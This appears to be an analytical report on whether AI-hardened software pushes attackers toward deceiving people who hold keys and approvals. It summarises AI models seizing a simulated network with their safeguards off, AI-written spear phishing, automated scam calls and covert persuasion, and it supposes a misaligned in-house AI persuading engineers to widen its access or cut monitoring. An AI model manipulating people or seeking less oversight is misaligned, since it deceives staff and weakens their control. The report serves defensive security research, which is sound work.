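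Axiom, which develops a system for proving that programs ran correctly, describes a flaw that the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash disclosed in June 2026. The flaw could have let someone spend the same money repeatedly and so create unlimited counterfeit coins. Four years of testing and audits had missed it. A security researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models, but a thief with a comparable model could have found it first.

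Thieves can increasingly afford to search for software flaws. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven generally available AI models on a real, critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The flaw was not in the models' training data. The best of the older models ran for 25 hours and used $350 of computing without finding it. A model available in July 2026 found it for $43, and one available in September found it in 13 minutes for $4.24, about a tenth of the July price. The test covered only one flaw, which an attacker would still have to turn into a working attack, and Xint sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

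Whether this helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on how quickly patches reach the computers that need them. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June. Attacks had not risen comparably, but Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected that they would, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can let an AI agent act on a stranger's network and accept that something may break, but the owner of a hospital network has to test a change first and may need permission to switch off a system that people are using.

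By November the NCSC was reporting a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin, 2026). The agency said attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply, with freely available tools and inexpensive AI models. So record patching had not yet made attackers give up on technical routes, even where the defence was already well known.

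### The December network test

AISI ran its test on a network with good defences, called Zero Energy, so the results are harder to blame on carelessness than those attacks are. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. In earlier tests, AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it planted none this time because it wanted to see whether a model could discover a way in for itself.

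Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists some of its protections. Corporate, management and research systems were in separate administrative domains. Administrators had a dedicated workstation for privileged work, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and software monitored individual computers for malicious activity. The models started on a computer with access to the network but no login for any of the company's domains. They were told to gain administrative control of the research systems and received no further guidance.

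| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They devised experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

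Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- *Safeguards.* AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't reflect what a member of the public could do with them.
- *Defenders.* No human or AI responder was watching. In a real company, someone might have noticed an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run.
- *Software.* AISI had switched off some Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
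- *Starting access.* A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services directly, without first breaking into the computers that should have stood in the way.

Other test conditions could have made the models' task harder. The network was small, without the forgotten accounts and ageing software that most real networks have, and it had no real users for the models to deceive. AISI also notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results. On the other hand, most companies now rely partly on cloud services for logins and security. Zero Energy had none, so the result may not apply to those companies.

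The missing defenders are probably the most important of these conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model succeeded in all its tasks on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. Much of the improvement may therefore be less useful to an attacker when a defender watches the network and can remove intruders. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which are a stricter test than a network with no one on duty.

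OpenAI nevertheless rates both models "Critical", the top category on its own risk scale, and AISI thinks its results support this rating. By OpenAI's definition, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

Every run succeeded, so the expected cost per success for GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly $168, excluding the cost of getting onto the network and of obtaining a model without safeguards. If defenders stopped 99 attempts out of 100 and the attacker could simply keep trying, a success would cost only about $17,000. Detection therefore has to lead the defender to shut the attacker out or repair whatever let the attacker in, rather than just interrupt the attempt.

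### An earlier forecast

AISI's result also bears on O'Neill and Heiding's forecast that AI would become good at deception before it became good at hacking. In May 2025 they observed that AI tools couldn't automate steps such as writing malware for a particular network, and struggled to carry out a sophisticated attack from start to finish. Nineteen months later, two models could take over a whole simulated network unaided.

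Their reason was that deception tolerates error, but much of hacking does too, because computers provide feedback. An AI model can try something, read the error message and try again, as the models did on Zero Energy. An employee who receives a suspicious message may just delete it or report it to the security team.

However, the forecast compared two rates of progress, and AISI's test measures only the technical one. AI could have become better at deceiving people just as quickly. The test does undermine any plan that relied on technical attacks staying difficult for AI while defenders dealt with deception first.

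### Which systems have hardened

The clearest improvement is in logins where a passkey or hardware key is the only way in. Components with proofs about the code that actually runs are also much harder to attack, within the limits of their specifications, but they are still a tiny part of the software in use. Proofs protect people only once someone adopts the verified version, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists adoption as a barrier, alongside missing tools and cost. Large, actively maintained products such as Firefox have probably also become harder to attack for users who install updates, because the developers can use AI to search for flaws and can send a fix to millions of people at once.

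The technical route is more open in connected devices. Geller's *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026) treats a batch of newly discovered flaws as evidence of continuing weakness in critical infrastructure. Such devices are often hard to update, and manufacturers may have stopped supporting them. Many ordinary company networks are similarly exposed. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

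So the first part of the displacement claim holds for some well-maintained systems but not for many others, and a single organisation may have both. Suppose an employer requires hardware keys for email but leaves an old remote-access server unpatched. The keys stop attackers from phishing employees for passwords, but the technical route through the server is still open. An attacker then has more reason to try the server than to telephone the help desk.

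## Estimate how far AI can move a person

The worked example of attack costs assumed that AI cut the price of each attempted attack on a person to a fifth and doubled its chance of success. Those figures were invented, but experiments offer some evidence about the real ones. Some test whether AI can change people's opinions, usually about politics. Others test whether it can get people to do something, such as sign a petition, click a link or read out confidential information. An attacker needs people to act, and AI's skill at changing opinions is a poor guide to whether it can make them do so.

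### Changing what people think

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They released the results in June and revised them in November.

In the first three experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a UK policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a partner, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

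The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champions. The researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive ones. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

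| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about a point, which could be due to chance. The 4.1-point lead comes from the second experiment alone. Measured the same way, the lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

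The models normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

A persuader who writes faster can make more claims. At full speed, the models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, against about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, and participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied. An administrator who is quickly given a long, detailed case for an exception may also struggle to spot false claims,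 although they can usually take more time to check.

Slowing a conversation is therefore a possible defence, but it would remove only the AI's lead over skilled human persuaders. The slowed models still persuaded people about as well as coached debating champions, and an attacker can run many copies at once. The experiment may also have made the humans slower than real fraudsters, because they couldn't paste in prepared text.

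When the researchers went back to 2,782 participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline matters more to a political campaign than to a thief, who needs the target to agree only long enough to approve a transfer.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had earlier studied what makes a model persuasive in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British participants. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 percentage points, and giving it information about the participant added only 0.4.

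They also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. With this help, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o from August 2024. Criminals could run such a model on their own computers, where no developer can refuse them service.

The methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. When told to supply facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the added persuasiveness, though, because telling one model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive.

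*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with seven newer models and 19,145 participants. In the first, a chat with an AI model raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points on average, while a real campaigner's short video raised it by 13.5. The conversation format has an advantage over video, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because an earlier test in a similar setting found no clear difference between an older model and human persuasion.

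Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The instruction to supply facts and evidence, which had worked well before, cut the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13. A developer that tests every model with the same instruction may therefore underestimate how persuasive some of them are.

All these participants had agreed to talk about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the AI has to wait for a chance to raise it. They built a general-purpose chatbot and got 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group had a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the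 end of the eight weeks, another group had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The single conversation moved support for a specific payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by about 1 point, which could be chance. On a finer scale, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth the size of the single conversation's effect. One reason was that 40% of the people with the covert version never had a conversation in which the AI mentioned basic income.

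A criminal faces the same obstacle, because a stranger first has to get the employee to reply. An AI system inside a company may not face it if engineers already consult the system every day about permissions and monitoring, the subjects on which it might try to mislead them.

### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions and actions in the same conversations. AI models tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Persuasive chats raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points over neutral chats in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

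The conversations that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, which is close to zero. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, although it still added 16 points. A mixture of all the strategies added 24 points.

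Opinions shifted mainly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Help-desk workers already want to help a colleague who can't log in. If the same pattern holds for them, an attacker only needs to prompt them to act on that wish, which may be easier than changing their minds.

The last experiment with professional persuaders measured donations and found a similar result. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and let 2,888 participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised donations by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was therefore 14.7 pence. It was 10.8 pence in the June version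 of the paper, which Clark quoted in *Import AI 462*. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

AI can also steer people who think they are just getting help. In an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a book. Between 22% and 61% picked a sponsored one, depending on how the system promoted it, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

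Google DeepMind has developed a test of whether its models can manipulate people, meaning influence them by bypassing their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour the riskier of two funds. They told one version to use manipulative techniques and another not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

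Afterwards, participants could take small actions they believed were real, such as signing a petition or investing a bonus of about a dollar. Both versions of the model were better than the cards at getting people to sign petitions and invest their bonus. Neither was significantly better than the cards at getting people to act on food supplements.

On the policy questions, the version with manipulative instructions used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30% of its replies, compared with 9% for the other version. Yet it was no better at getting people to sign or invest. A company that monitors its AI systems only for such tactics could therefore miss a system that gets the same results with a calm, plausible request.

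Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a company with staff in several countries can't assume that one figure applies to all of them. The test also didn't put anyone in charge of access to a protected system, so it didn't measure how far AI can move people in that role, which is what a developer would need to know about its own employees.

### Trials of AI deception

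In the petition and donation experiments, participants knew what the AI wanted them to do. Phishing hides it. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear phishing, which means phishing tailored to its target. They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and told them to expect marketing emails. They then divided them into four groups:

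| Kind of email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

This is the same 54% that Jackson and colleagues cite in their work on AI cyber risk. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters. The human experts wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI researched each person and wrote individual ones. The equal click rates therefore show that AI can tailor emails without taking an expert's time, but not that it writes as well as an expert who tailors each email with the same care. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates.

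The researchers made sure their emails would reach people's inboxes, which a real attacker can't count on. In a separate test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%, which would make it useless as an office filter.

A much larger trial has since confirmed that tailoring helps. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues) started with the email addresses of about 7,700 people and used them to search for personal information. Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), a company blog post, identifies the recipients as employees of a German university, TU Braunschweig. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by one of the institutes involved, gives the advantage of tailored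 emails as a factor of three in one place and 2.4 in another. A defender needs the click rate as well as the ratio to work out a cost per success, because tripling could take the rate from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

Tailoring matters far more here than it did in the political experiments. This may be because mentioning someone's project by name makes a false message about it more believable, whereas knowing a voter's age does little to improve an argument about taxes.

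In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The emails had four levels of tailoring, from mentioning only the workplace to including the worker's name, job title and responsibilities, plus a colleague and a shared project. The odds that workers said they would click rose by 28% with each step up, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. But details that were vague, wrong or unsuited to email made workers suspicious.

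The workers knew that the emails were fake, so their answers don't predict how many would click on a normal day. As the emails became more detailed, workers who would not have clicked became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. A company that relies on early reports to warn others would get fewer warnings about the most convincing attacks.

Scam phone calls used to need a human caller for each victim. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that holds the conversation itself. In the experiment, 240 participants played employees of an invented company who had sensitive information to protect. The study compared four levels of warning but did not test human callers.

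Of all participants, 52% gave away sensitive information, ranging from 77% of those who had no warning to 33% of those who had the strongest warning. Each success cost an estimated $0.50 to $1.16, depending on how much the participants knew about the risk. Multiplying these costs by the success rates gives about 38 cents per call both with no warning and with the strongest one, so the strongest warning roughly doubled the cost of a success but still left it low.

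Some attackers build trust first, as those who targeted Drift did for months. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested this approach over a week with 22 volunteers who believed they were helping with research on how people form relationships online. Each volunteer messaged one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded about four (18%).

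The difference was only six people, so the exact percentages mean little. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, so some volunteers may just have preferred one app. The human partners had only six hours of training, whereas real fraudsters may have months of practice. But the volunteers also reported more trust in the AI on standard questionnaires and sent it most of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener".

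Popular safety filters would have been little help. In a separate test, they caught none of the conversations typical of these scams, because friendly conversation looks harmless until the final request. Any defence that examines messages one at a time has this problem.

### What carries over to a credential holder

A political argument succeeds when the other person understands the proposal and comes to agree with it. Most criminals only need the person to act, whether or not the person understands the request. By Crowell's account, Drift's signers didn't know what they were approving. The trials of phishing and phone calls are better evidence about attacks like that than the debates are.

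The debates are more relevant to a misaligned AI system inside a company. It could argue openly for wider access or less monitoring, and if the engineers it talks to have the authority to agree, it only needs to persuade them. Its ability to reply quickly and make more claims than anyone has time to check would then matter a great deal.

Procedures can make persuasion less useful. If an administrator must call an employee back on a known number before resetting a password, the caller's story makes no difference as long as the administrator follows the rule. The warnings in the telephone trial were a weaker protection, since people still had to recognise the danger themselves, but they cut disclosure by more than half. Employees sometimes skip procedures, however, perhaps especially for someone they have come to like. None of these trials measured how often AI can get them to do so.

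Experiments may make people look either easier or harder to deceive than they are at work. Participants had little to lose by signing a petition or giving away an invented company's secrets, while an administrator might lose their job for being deceived. But most participants could give the conversation their full attention, while an administrator may be dealing with thirty other requests. Participants who know they are judging phishing may also be unusually suspicious.

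The age of the trials adds to the uncertainty. The 2024 trials of emails and phone calls used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, and none of the trials tested the GPT-6 models that took over AISI's simulated network. Newer models probably write more convincing messages, and email filters and employees' habits may also have changed.

Clicking a link is also only the first step. If the employee uses a passkey, the attacker still has to get them to install a program or approve a request, and some people will refuse at each stage. If half of the people targeted click, a tenth of those who click continue, and a tenth of those who continue approve, the attacker succeeds with one person in 200.

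Even a very low success rate can be enough when attempts are cheap. If the telephone trial exaggerated success a hundredfold, so that only one in 300 warned employees would really give anything away, each success would still cost only about $116 at 38 cents per call. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's network at a typical cost of $168. Both figures leave out much of what a real attack would cost, and the hundredfold correction is a guess, so they don't show which route is cheaper. They do show that running the AI may cost an attacker very little on either route.

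A low price helps an attacker less when there are few people to call. At one success in 300 calls, an attacker who calls each of a company's forty administrators once has about a 12% chance of deceiving at least one. With five signers, the chance is under 2%, and far lower if two of them must independently make the same mistake. An attacker with so few targets has more reason to spend months on each. The week-long friendship trial is the closest evidence on that approach, and only 22 people completed it.

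### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measured how often AI can get a real credential holder, working under normal procedures, to approve something harmful, which is what a defender would most like to know. The closest experiments either used real employees but measured clicks, or asked for something closer to a secret but used participants playing a role.

There are good reasons for the gap. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field experiment would have meant sending highly personal deceptive messages to real workplaces. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) likewise asked people how suspicious AI-written emails looked, citing "substantial ethical concerns" about testing such emails on their intended targets.

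Employers can overcome some of these difficulties. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) describes an 11-month trial with about 9,000 university employees. The trial used the university's own system for simulated phishing, which records whether people click and whether they enter their login details. A trial of credential holders could also record whether they approve a request that looks real but opens nothing of value. The holders could agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing their timing or form.

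The trial would need skilled human attackers for comparison, because AI adds to the danger only if it succeeds more often or costs less than they do. It should run long enough to include approaches that begin with weeks of ordinary friendly contact. It should also count the people who report an attempt, since one report can end the attack on everyone. To test displacement, the researchers would need to give a second team the same budget to attack the same organisation's software, and compare the cost per success.

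A trial would need many participants. If the true success rate is 1%, it would need about 300 credential holders to have a 95% chance of recording even one success. It would need about 2,300 in each group to distinguish reliably between a 1% rate for human attackers and a 2% rate for AI. Few organisations have that many administrators or signers, so a useful trial would probably have to involve dozens of employers using the same kind of test request.

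## Look for a shift in the attack record

Suppose a group of organisations suffers 60 technical intrusions and 40 successful attacks on its people in one year, then hardens its software. The next year it suffers 30 technical intrusions and another 40 successful attacks on its people. Attacks on people have risen from 40% to 57% of the total because technical intrusions halved, not because attackers switched to targeting people.

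Displacement would mean that attacks on people increased, and by more than they would have without the hardening. The second condition is harder to check, because attacks of every kind may be increasing, or AI may have made deception easier everywhere, including at organisations that hardened nothing. Record-keepers may also have changed what they count.

### A test from criminology

Criminologists have the same problem with burglary. If a council fits better locks on one estate and burglaries rise on the next, the burglars may have moved, or burglary may be rising across the whole city. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe a measure they developed to tell these apart, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses crime counts from the protected area, from a nearby area that offenders might move to, and from a control area that the scheme doesn't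 affect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives it as:

WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

R is the number of crimes in the protected area, D the number in the area offenders might move to, and C the number in the control area. The small letters b and a mean before and after. Dividing by C removes any trend that affects the whole city. The first bracket then measures what happened in the area offenders might move to, and the second measures how well the protection worked.

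A WDQ of zero means crime did not change in the neighboring area. At −0.5, crime there rose by half as much as it fell in the protected area. Below −1, displacement has wiped out the gain, according to the center's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*. A positive WDQ means crime fell in the neighboring area too, which is called diffusion of benefits.

The center says the formulas work for any form of displacement, so they can be adapted to attack routes. R becomes technical intrusions at the organisations that hardened their software, D becomes attacks on people at the same organisations, and C becomes all attacks at similar organisations that did not harden. With invented figures:

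| What happened | Technical intrusions | Attacks on people | Control group | Human share afterwards | WDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switched | 60 → 30 | 40 → 40 | 100 → 100 | 57% | 0 |
| Half the lost intrusions moved to people | 60 → 30 | 40 → 55 | 100 → 100 | 65% | −0.5 |
| All crime rose by half | 60 → 45 | 40 → 60 | 100 → 150 | 57% | 0 |
| Better software also protected people | 60 → 30 | 40 → 28 | 100 → 100 | 48% | +0.4 |
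| AI doubled attacks on people everywhere | 60 → 30 | 40 → 80 | 100 → 140 | 73% | −0.44 |

The share of attacks aimed at people rises from 40% in every row, even where the number of those attacks fell by 30%. The WDQ does better, but it wrongly indicates displacement in the last row. Attacks on people doubled at the control organisations too, so the hardening can't have caused the increase. Directly comparing attacks on people at the hardened and control organisations correctly shows no displacement. Any study of AI and displacement needs this comparison, because AI may be changing how much effort deception takes everywhere at once.

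The control group can also mislead if attackers move to it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* advises choosing comparison areas that neither the scheme nor any other change could have contaminated. This is harder for hacking than for burglary, because a hacker can attack almost any company in the world. If the 30 missing intrusions in the first row all moved to the control organisations, raising their total from 100 to 130, the WDQ would be +0.25. That would look like diffusion of benefits, even though the attackers had only switched targets.

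Small numbers also make a shift hard to detect. If attacks on people rise from 40 to 55, chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in eight. A single organisation rarely has even 40 successful attacks, so the test needs records pooled from many organisations, for example by an insurer that knows when each client hardened its systems.

Finally, *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* states that analysts can attribute displacement to a scheme only if crime fell in the area it protected. Similarly, they can attribute a shift toward people who hold keys and approvals to stronger technical security only if technical intrusions fell first, at least relative to the control group.

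### How often criminals switch

In ordinary crime, displacement is less common than many people assume. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of schemes that made particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks or lighting. In 572 checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits, the evaluators found signs of displacement in 26% and of diffusion in 27%. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the scheme's reduction in crime.

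A breakdown published by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing is less reassuring for computer security. Diffusion was more common than displacement between places, at 37% against 23%. But switching from software to people is a change of tactics, and for tactics displacement was more common than diffusion, at 22% against 12%. Displacement was also more common for changes of target, at 33% against 24%. The tactical figures come from only 49 checks, with 11 cases of displacement and 6 of diffusion, so the difference could be chance.

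These rates are a rough guide even for burglary. The center warns that many of the evaluations had weak designs, and that the reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Some displacement will also have gone unnoticed, because offenders can move to another police force's area or to a crime that victims seldom report. The center gives internet fraud as an example of a crime that is hard to detect.

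Attackers who steal keys and approvals probably switch tactics more readily than the average burglar. The center lists strong motivation, familiarity with the alternative and nearby opportunities as the main factors that make displacement more likely. Career criminals who want money are also more likely to look for another way than people who steal on impulse. A ransomware gang is professional, wants money and has opportunities everywhere. But offenders also prefer methods they already know, which would keep some hackers using technical attacks. One in five is therefore a reasonable starting guess for how often hardening leads to a visible change of tactics, and there is good reason to guess higher for professional criminals.

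### After chip cards

Britain's switch from signatures to chips and PINs, which Böhme and Moore used as an example, left an unusually good record. Banks issued most of the new cards between 2003 and 2006. APACS, the payments industry's trade body at the time, published losses by type:

| Fraud on British cards | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face in British shops | £219 million | £73 million |
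| Online, by phone or by post | £151 million | £291 million |
| Abroad | £93 million | £208 million |
| All card fraud | £505 million | £535 million |

Shops' losses fell by £146 million, while fraud without the physical card rose by £140 million and fraud abroad rose by £115 million, though these last two categories can overlap. Total losses were slightly higher three years after the banks began to see the benefits. From these figures alone, the fraud appears to have moved elsewhere entirely.

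But the value of online shopping rose about sixfold between 2001 and 2008, while fraud without the card rose about 3.4 times. Much of the increase in fraud might have happened without chips, and a pound spent online was becoming less likely to end in fraud. The United States saw a similar pattern when it adopted chips later. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

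Criminals clearly shifted their attacks in both countries, though the figures don't show how much of the shift was due to the growth of online shopping. They mostly moved to places where nobody checked the chip, which is weak evidence that they would start deceiving authorised people.

British banks have also measured that kind of deception. In 2021, customers lost £583 million to criminals who tricked them into making bank transfers, up from £421 million the year before, while card fraud fell from £574 million to £525 million. Banks were introducing stronger checks on online card payments at the time, so this fits displacement towards people better than the earlier episode does. However, the pandemic had also left people at home and shopping online. By 2024, losses from tricked transfers had fallen to £451 million, so if criminals did move to that route, it became less profitable.

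### After extra login codes

In 2021, Google began requiring a second step at login, such as a code or a prompt on a phone, for more than 150 million people who had not asked for it. The following February, it reported that takeovers of their accounts had fallen by half. A password alone was no longer enough to log in to these accounts, and most of the attackers who relied on passwords did not find another way in.

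Some attackers did adapt. They relayed login codes through fake login pages, or sent approval prompts until a tired user accepted one. Microsoft reported in October 2024 that relay attacks had risen 146% in a year. Yet more than 99% of the 600 million daily attacks on its customers' logins were still attempts to guess or reuse passwords. Attempts are a poor measure of harm, because guessing millions of passwords by machine takes almost no effort. But the figure does show that attackers still used most of their attempts to look for accounts without a second login step.

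The attackers who shifted furthest toward people targeted the help desk. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business, describes a criminal group, active since at least early 2022, whose members impersonate employees and ask help-desk staff to reset passwords and change the settings for extra login checks. This is the clearest case of displacement to a credential holder, since the caller needs the help desk only because the password is no longer enough. But this was also a small group of skilled English speakers, and remote work had helped them by making it normal for help-desk staff to assist colleagues they had never met.

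### After encrypted messengers

WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption in April 2016, and Signal was built with it. Anyone who intercepts a message on the network gets only scrambled text. In February 2025 Google reported that groups linked to Russia were reading Signal messages without breaking the encryption. They tricked users into approving a link to the attackers' own device, a feature meant for people who want their messages on a laptop as well as a phone. New messages then went to the attackers' device as well as the user's.

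Here the user is the credential holder and the approval is a scanned code. This episode fits the claim most closely but has the poorest figures. Google described campaigns but did not count them before and after, so a WDQ cannot be calculated. The war in Ukraine had also made soldiers' private chats far more valuable, which would have increased attacks by every route.

Spies also kept using technical methods. When encryption stopped them from reading messages on the network, they targeted the devices at each end as well as the people holding them. The same Google report covered malware that copied Signal messages from infected computers and phones. WhatsApp said that spyware had targeted about 1,400 of its users in 2019, and about 90 in a separate campaign disclosed in January 2025.

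### From flawed code to stolen keys

The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $3.8 billion in cryptocurrency thefts in 2022. Of this, $3.1 billion came from decentralised finance, or DeFi, where programs hold and trade customers' money without a central operator. DeFi losses fell to $1.1 billion in 2023. In 2024, stolen private keys accounted for 44% of the $2.2 billion stolen from all kinds of service. The total in 2025 was $3.4 billion, more than two fifths of it from Bybit, where signers approved a transaction they did not understand.

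The value held in DeFi fell by about three quarters during 2022, so thieves had much less to steal there the following year. That could explain the change even if thieves did not give up on flawed code and turn to the people with keys. Attacks on people were also already profitable in 2022, when code was at its weakest. That year's total included more than $600 million from the Ronin bridge, where North Korean hackers had obtained signing keys after approaching staff with a fake job offer.

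Some evidence suggests that DeFi did become more secure. Chainalysis noted in December 2025 that losses had stayed low even though deposits had recovered. Attackers therefore probably did shift partly to other targets, though each year's figures depend on a few very large thefts. Without the Bybit theft, the 2025 total would be about $1.9 billion, which is less than the 2024 total. Key theft also doesn't always involve deceiving someone, because malware can copy a key without anyone's consent.

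### What the 2025 breach data show

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, drawn from almost a hundred police forces, insurers, investigators and other contributors. It counts how attackers first got in:

| First step in the breach | Previous edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 20% | 31% |
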